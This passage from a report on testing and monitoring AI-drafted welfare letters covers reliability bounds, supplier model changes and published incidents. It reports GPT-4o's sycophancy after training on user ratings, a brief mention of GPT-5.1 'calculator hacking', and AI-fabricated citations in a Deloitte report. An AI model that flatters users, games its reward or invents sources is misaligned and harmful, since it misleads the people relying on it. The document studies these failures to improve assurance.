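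The same approach can justify a limited next step. Consider a failure that should never happen, such as a draft that includes another claimant's personal details. The system has no access to other claimants' files, so the assessor is 90% confident that the failure is impossible. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses a belief of this form about catastrophic failures. Before any drafts exist, the most pessimistic prior allows a 10% chance that the very first one will fail. After 1,000 clean drafts, the chance of any such failure is at most:

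- 0.4% in the next 100 drafts
- 2.6% in the next 1,000
- 7.3% in the next 10,000

The bound on risk depends only on the ratio of new drafts to past clean drafts, so after 10,000 clean drafts the next 10,000 carry a risk of at most 2.6%. An agency can therefore keep the risk of each step small by never making a step larger than its clean record so far, even though it could not have justified the full volume on the first day. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of failure-free operation for sequences of this kind.

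Bishop and colleagues turned the idea into a deployment policy for self-driving cars, which they call confidence bootstrapping. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the policy, which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative bound on failure-free operation over a limited future period. Safe operation then tightens the bound for the next stage. This justifies a staged release better than choosing a round number of cases does.

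The argument works for leaked personal details, because software can search every draft for them, but not for misread clauses, because a draft that looks clean may still contain one. It also assumes that cases are independent, when the agency's questions are often about the same few clauses. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that test results are independent. If the system is certain to have faults, a longer clean run can eventually lower the assessor's conservative confidence, since the run may mean only that the tests resemble one another. If the system might be free of faults, more clean tests can't lower that confidence, but it levels off short of certainty.

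### When the supplier changes the model

A clean record is evidence only about the version of the system that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time without seeing one. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system they examined, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold.

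A new model from the supplier is a much bigger change than a repair. It may be better on average but worse on the household clause. The supplier may also release it without asking the agency or giving any notice. Lenz points out that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, but the performance of generative AI may drift even when the manufacturer has changed nothing.

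How much of the old record still counts depends on what the agency can show about the change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites methods for carrying evidence over from before a change, some of which assume that the change is an improvement. In the agency's table, an assessor with good grounds for 90% confidence in the new version needs 187 clean reviews, while one with only 50% confidence needs 734. The supplier's announcement that the model is better isn't good grounds for confidence, because the supplier hasn't tested it on this law.

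The agency can prevent surprise model changes through version pinning, which means arranging to use one fixed version until it chooses to move. Its record then still describes the system in use. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes. Covington reports that FDA is asking what contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to suppliers' updates. But the law and the questions can still change while the model is pinned, and suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. The agency should also pin its model judge, because a change in the judge could otherwise look like a change in the drafts.

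A contract is easier to trust if the agency can check that the supplier is complying with it. In 2024 Innolitics proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to detect unannounced model changes by a supplier. If the agency ran 200 synthetic cases and a new model changed the verdict, amount or date in 2% of answers, there would be a 98% chance of seeing at least one change. Answers also vary between runs of the same model, so staff first need to learn how many changes are normal. The test can detect that the model has changed but can't show whether it has become worse.

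When the agency moves to a new version, retesting takes less expert time than the first test. The agency runs the new version on the 600 questions whose drafts its experts have already reviewed, and compares the verdicts, amounts and dates with those in the old drafts. If 60 drafts differ, experts read those and perhaps 60 of the 540 that match, in case the wording has become misleading. This takes 20 hours instead of 100. If they find nothing seriously wrong, the new version has done about as well as the old one on the same random sample. The agency can't reuse this sample indefinitely, because staff will gradually adjust the prompt to suit those 600 questions and claimants will start asking new ones.

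The agency should also match the amount of retesting to the change, and it can decide this beforehand. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering controls ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA's permission before the change. One option is a predetermined change control plan, in which FDA approves certain changes in advance, along with how the manufacturer will test them. The agency's version might require the nightly test for a new document, the 600-question comparison for a new prompt, and shadow running as well for a new model.

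### Trading certainty before release for monitoring after it

If monitoring can find faults that testing can't, an organisation might reasonably test less before release. According to a sentence Innolitics quotes, the FDA is considering whether "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring.

Innolitics, which has a commercial interest in the matter, strongly favours monitoring after release. It argues that a study before release measures one version, frozen months before launch, on one population, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring, it says, covers the real product with real users and catches failures nobody could have predicted. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association has also told FDA that some risks of adaptive AI may emerge only after deployment.

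Delaying release also causes harm. In the invented example, 260 claimants a month are harmed while caseworkers answer alone, or about 180 in three weeks. A system with a 1% error rate would write about 70 seriously wrong drafts in the same three weeks before an audit was likely to find one. On those figures, the agency would do less harm by releasing early and monitoring closely.

Innolitics adds that any serious manufacturer would run the monitoring anyway. This weakens its case somewhat, because a manufacturer can hardly ask FDA for a lighter review in exchange for something it would do anyway. Monitoring does make extra testing less valuable, because faults go unnoticed for less time, but only if the monitoring is good enough to find them.

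CTA, a technology trade association, has told FDA that there are few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative AI tools in healthcare and how. Arnold & Porter notes that FDA is also asking how to divide the work between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects that FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". Those companies have little to gain from finding faults in products they have already released.

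FDA may also lack the power to enforce such a bargain, since Lenz thinks the proposed controls after release may require new legal authority. She recalls that earlier FDA guidance let data gathered after release fill some gaps in the evidence on a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

Whether the trade makes sense depends largely on the kind of error. It works best when somebody will see the error, when they will see it soon, and when the organisation can still undo the harm. The agency's errors differ widely on all three counts:

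| Error | Who would notice | Can the agency undo it? | Can monitoring replace some testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong office address | The claimant, within days | Yes | Yes |
| Payment estimate too high | The claimant, at the first payment | Mostly, unless they have spent the money | Partly |
| Eligible person told they don't qualify | Hardly anyone | Yes, if the law allows back payment | Only with audits and phone calls |
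| Deadline given too late | The claimant, after missing it | Often not | No |

If the experts and the model share a misreading that affects 2% of drafts, monitoring may not reveal it until a court rules. If that took fourteen months, as it did for SNAP, the agency would send about 2,800 wrong answers. More testing before release wouldn't have found the misreading either, and caseworkers working alone would probably have given the same wrong answers. For these errors, the agency gains little from more testing or monitoring. Its record of which drafts depend on which clause is more useful, because it lets the agency reopen those cases after a ruling.

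Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that society might set less stringent requirements for some systems early in their working lives. They wanted people to debate this openly as a question of acceptable risk, without overstating the technical evidence. The agency could follow this advice by setting the terms for early release in its assurance case before testing. It might agree to release the model for questions about offices and documents after 300 clean drafts, with an upper bound of 1%, and keep questions about deadlines to the full standard. In return, it would commit to the weekly audit, the phone calls and the rule for halting, name someone outside the project who can order the halt, and have the early release end automatically if the audits stop.

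## What published incident reports show

The invented agency's plan relies on testing to catch most faults and on monitoring to catch the rest before they do much damage. Incident reports, which explain what went wrong with a system in use, show how similar plans have worked elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published several since 2025. For organisations that use AI without building it, the best accounts come from auditors, a tribunal and official letters.

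### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists more worrying effects, such as fuelling users' anger and urging them to act impulsively.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally showed good results. In an A/B test, which compared users of the new version with other users, people seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some of the experienced model designers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in its release process measured it.

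OpenAI gave good figures more weight than a vague objection and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The A/B test failed because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also started using to train the model, along with thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A flattering model will do well on a test of whether users are pleased. The agency would make the same mistake as OpenAI if it adjusted its prompt until caseworkers accepted more drafts and then cited the acceptance rate as evidence that the drafts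 were right.

OpenAI could have used a metamorphic test, presenting the same business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's and checking whether the model's opinion changed. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

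Their account differs from OpenAI's on some important points. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. The late March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI recognised the problem about a month after the March version, although company leaders had begun receiving puzzling emails from users in March.

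Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, but OpenAI didn't introduce a less validating default model until August.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to offer some users early access before a launch, and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. Such promises matter only when a launch is at stake, which is the case for thresholds that bind the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". This shows that OpenAI will sometimes withhold a finished model, though it doesn't prove that the 2025 changes were responsible. OpenAI removed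 GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after withdrawing it once before and bringing it back because some paying users preferred it (OpenAI, 2026).

### Faults that arrive after the tests

Anthropic's incidents involved models that people were already using. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's public status page, records how the company investigated reports of poor output and fixed the causes by mid-September 2025. One bug worsened a small percentage of replies from Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September, and another affected some replies from two models between 26 August and 5 September (dates quoted on a software developer's blog; Willison, 2025).

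Tests run before those models were released couldn't have revealed bugs that appeared later. Pinning the model's version might not have helped customers either, because a supplier can introduce a fault in the software that runs a model without changing the model. The agency's nightly test would catch a fault that affected most answers. But a bug that spoiled 1% of answers would produce only about two bad ones in a run of 200 synthetic cases, which staff could easily mistake for normal variation.

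Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, gives much more detail. Claude Code is a tool that writes and edits software. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so Anthropic had far more ground truth than the agency has. Even so, it made three changes in seven weeks that it later had to reverse or repair:

- On 4 March it reduced how long the model reasoned by default, because long waits had made the tool seem frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they preferred the better results.
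- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour or more. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, after weeks of testing had shown no decline. A broader set of tests later included one on which scores fell by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

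Each change exposed a different weakness. Tests of shorter reasoning accurately showed its drawbacks, but Anthropic misjudged what users would accept. The reasoning bug was hard to reproduce because two unrelated experiments hid it in most staff sessions. The tests of the length instruction were too narrow.

The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic's tests and internal use did not initially reproduce the faults, and the company credits users who sent specific examples with helping to find them. Some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that Anthropic had "gaslit" them by taking so long to acknowledge a problem.

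Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact version customers get, to run broad tests on every change to its standing instructions, and to introduce risky changes gradually. The agency's 600-question comparison serves a similar purpose. If a new prompt made 3% of drafts worse, the comparison would show about 18 worse drafts, provided the experts recognised the decline.

Some faults are too minor in any single answer to prompt a complaint. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. No failing test drew attention to the habit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* explains that a reward for good answers in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured such metaphors. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.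 OpenAI switched the personality off in March 2026.

Mentions of goblins do little harm, but a needless condition could start appearing in the agency's letters in the same way. Staff could check for this without an answer key by comparing how often common phrases appear in each model version's drafts, separately for each type of question.

### Answers that somebody could have looked up

Correct answers already existed for many of the questions that New York City, Air Canada and Deloitte faced, an advantage the invented agency lacks.

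New York launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. The NYC Mayor's Office presented it as a pilot in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), reporters found about half a year later that the chatbot's answers allowed employers to take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords to turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also got the minimum wage wrong or failed to give it. A city lawyer could probably have written an answer key for such questions in a few days.

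New York City has produced little evidence that anyone tested its chatbot for wrong or inconsistent answers. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a one-page summary of testing from 2023, which had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether the tests had covered such answers. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, knew of the danger. The Markup (2024) quotes him as saying "That can't happen to government" after alluding to Air Canada's chatbot.

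The city kept the chatbot online after the reporters published their findings, Offenhartz reported for the Associated Press (*New York City's AI chatbot*, 2024). The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and seemed to restrict the questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover other government services.

The city and its auditors later disagreed about how well the chatbot worked, mostly because they divided the negative ratings by different totals. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the city put it at around 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure measures how many users were dissatisfied. If each rating concerned a separate question, the share of answers that dissatisfied users could be anywhere from 2% to 99%, depending on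 what users thought of the answers they didn't rate.

New York City claimed that its chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The city's Comptroller recalculated the August figures using the number of questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. An expert review of 300 randomly chosen answers would have been more informative than either set of figures. The auditors asked the chatbot the same question about restaurant rubbish twice. It declined to answer the first time and gave a detailed reply the second, an inconsistency anyone could have found before launch.

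The city took the chatbot down in early February 2026, nearly two years after the reporters exposed its errors. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable", but he brought it up as a potential budget saving.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes how Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but its reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. On 8 February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could correct it.

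A year later the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. It gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's nature, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. The ruling doesn't mention testing. Comparing the reply with the linked page would have revealed the contradiction. The agency can check its drafts the same way where the documents they cite are clear.

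Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare claimants, under a contract that CFO Dive values at about A$440,000. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that didn't exist. A welfare academic discovered this, and a journalist passed on the discovery on 22 August. In letters released by DEWR (2025), Deloitte acknowledged that staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and complete citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI tools for analysing computer code.

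The main evidence of quality should have been Deloitte's own review. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". Three days before the date of the final report, an official listed 11 footnotes with broken links as formatting issues, according to emails released by DEWR (2025). The broken links were a reason to look up a few references, though only a faint warning, since eight of them just had a stray space in the address and a broken link doesn't prove that somebody invented the source. A later line-by-line check flagged one of the non-existent books in the second footnote.

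Deloitte repaid more than A$97,000 and supplied a corrected version on 26 September. It maintains that the corrections don't affect its findings. Readers can check a citation much more easily than a judgement about a welfare system, so the false citations made it harder to trust the parts they couldn't check.

### What incident reports leave out

The time before somebody noticed, or before the organisation fixed the fault, varied from days to months:

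| Incident | Who raised the alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | About 2 days after the full release |
| Claude bugs, 2025 | Reports of poor output | Up to 30 days until the fix |
| Claude Code changes, 2026 | Users | 4, 15 and 34 days until the fix |
| New York's chatbot | Reporters | About half a year |
| Air Canada's chatbot | A customer | 89 days until an employee acknowledged the error |
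| Deloitte's report | An academic and a journalist | 49 days from the report's date |

None of these accounts credits a random audit with discovering the fault. The organisations may not have run one, and faults that an audit catches early seldom make the news, so the accounts don't show that audits are ineffective.

Most incident reports also omit the total number of outputs, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Three published errors in 10,000 letters amount to a higher rate than 12 in 400,000. Even when the total is known, the rate includes only the errors that somebody found, so an agency that audits carefully may look worse than one that never checks.

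Visible failures get more attention than hidden ones. Suppose an agency sends 40 letters with a garbled name and 40 that wrongly tell people they don't qualify. If half of the first group complain but only one in twenty of the second group do, the agency receives 20 complaints about names and 2 about eligibility. Anyone judging by complaints alone would think the trivial error was ten times as common as the serious one.

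OpenAI had models review conversations and found some evidence of hidden failures. When a user's mood worsened, the conversation was roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's published rules for its models. The reviewing models also found some faults that users apparently couldn't detect. Such reviews can broaden the search for failures, but they depend on a model's judgment.

Companies also decide what to publish and in how much detail. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and compared the fuller second account to a good report on a service outage. But the second account didn't mention that the restored version was also too flattering. The public knows about Air Canada's error because one customer pursued a claim for C$880, and about Deloitte's correspondence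 because the department released it under freedom of information law.

Selective publication makes it hard to tell which warnings deserve attention. OpenAI's testers were right about GPT-4o, but testers may feel uneasy about many launches that turn out well. If they objected to ten launches and only one went wrong, the public would probably read about that one and not the nine false alarms. Canceled launches are also hard to learn from, because nobody finds out what the model would have done.

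### What a useful report would contain

The work by Williams and colleagues on forecasting misbehaviour has much of what incident reports lack. Besides freezing their forecasts and publishing their worst miss, they specified which conversations they had counted. The figures for ChatGPT exclude business customers' conversations and any with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those. A report on an incident could follow the same approach and give:

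- the versions of the model, prompt, documents and surrounding software, with the date of each change
- the results and thresholds from before release, including objections that managers overruled
- the number of outputs during the incident, the number that somebody checked, and how they chose them
- the number of people harmed, how sure the organisation is of that number, and how many it has contacted
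- the dates of the first warning, the organisation's acknowledgement and the repair
- evidence that the repair worked, from a fresh sample

In an invented example, the agency might report: "Between 3 and 21 March the system wrote 7,000 drafts. Experts checked a random 300 and found 3 that gave the wrong deadline. We estimate that 70 drafts had this error, and the number could plausibly be as high as 180. We are checking the deadlines in all 7,000 and contacting the claimants affected." A reader could compare these figures with another agency's report, or with the 0.5% limit.

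A report should also show whether the proposed new check would have caught the old fault. Anthropic did this for its reasoning bug by having two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking before release, though they call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. It is easier to design a check that catches a known fault than one that catches the next, so the organisation should also run the check on earlier changes that caused no trouble and publish how many it would have blocked.
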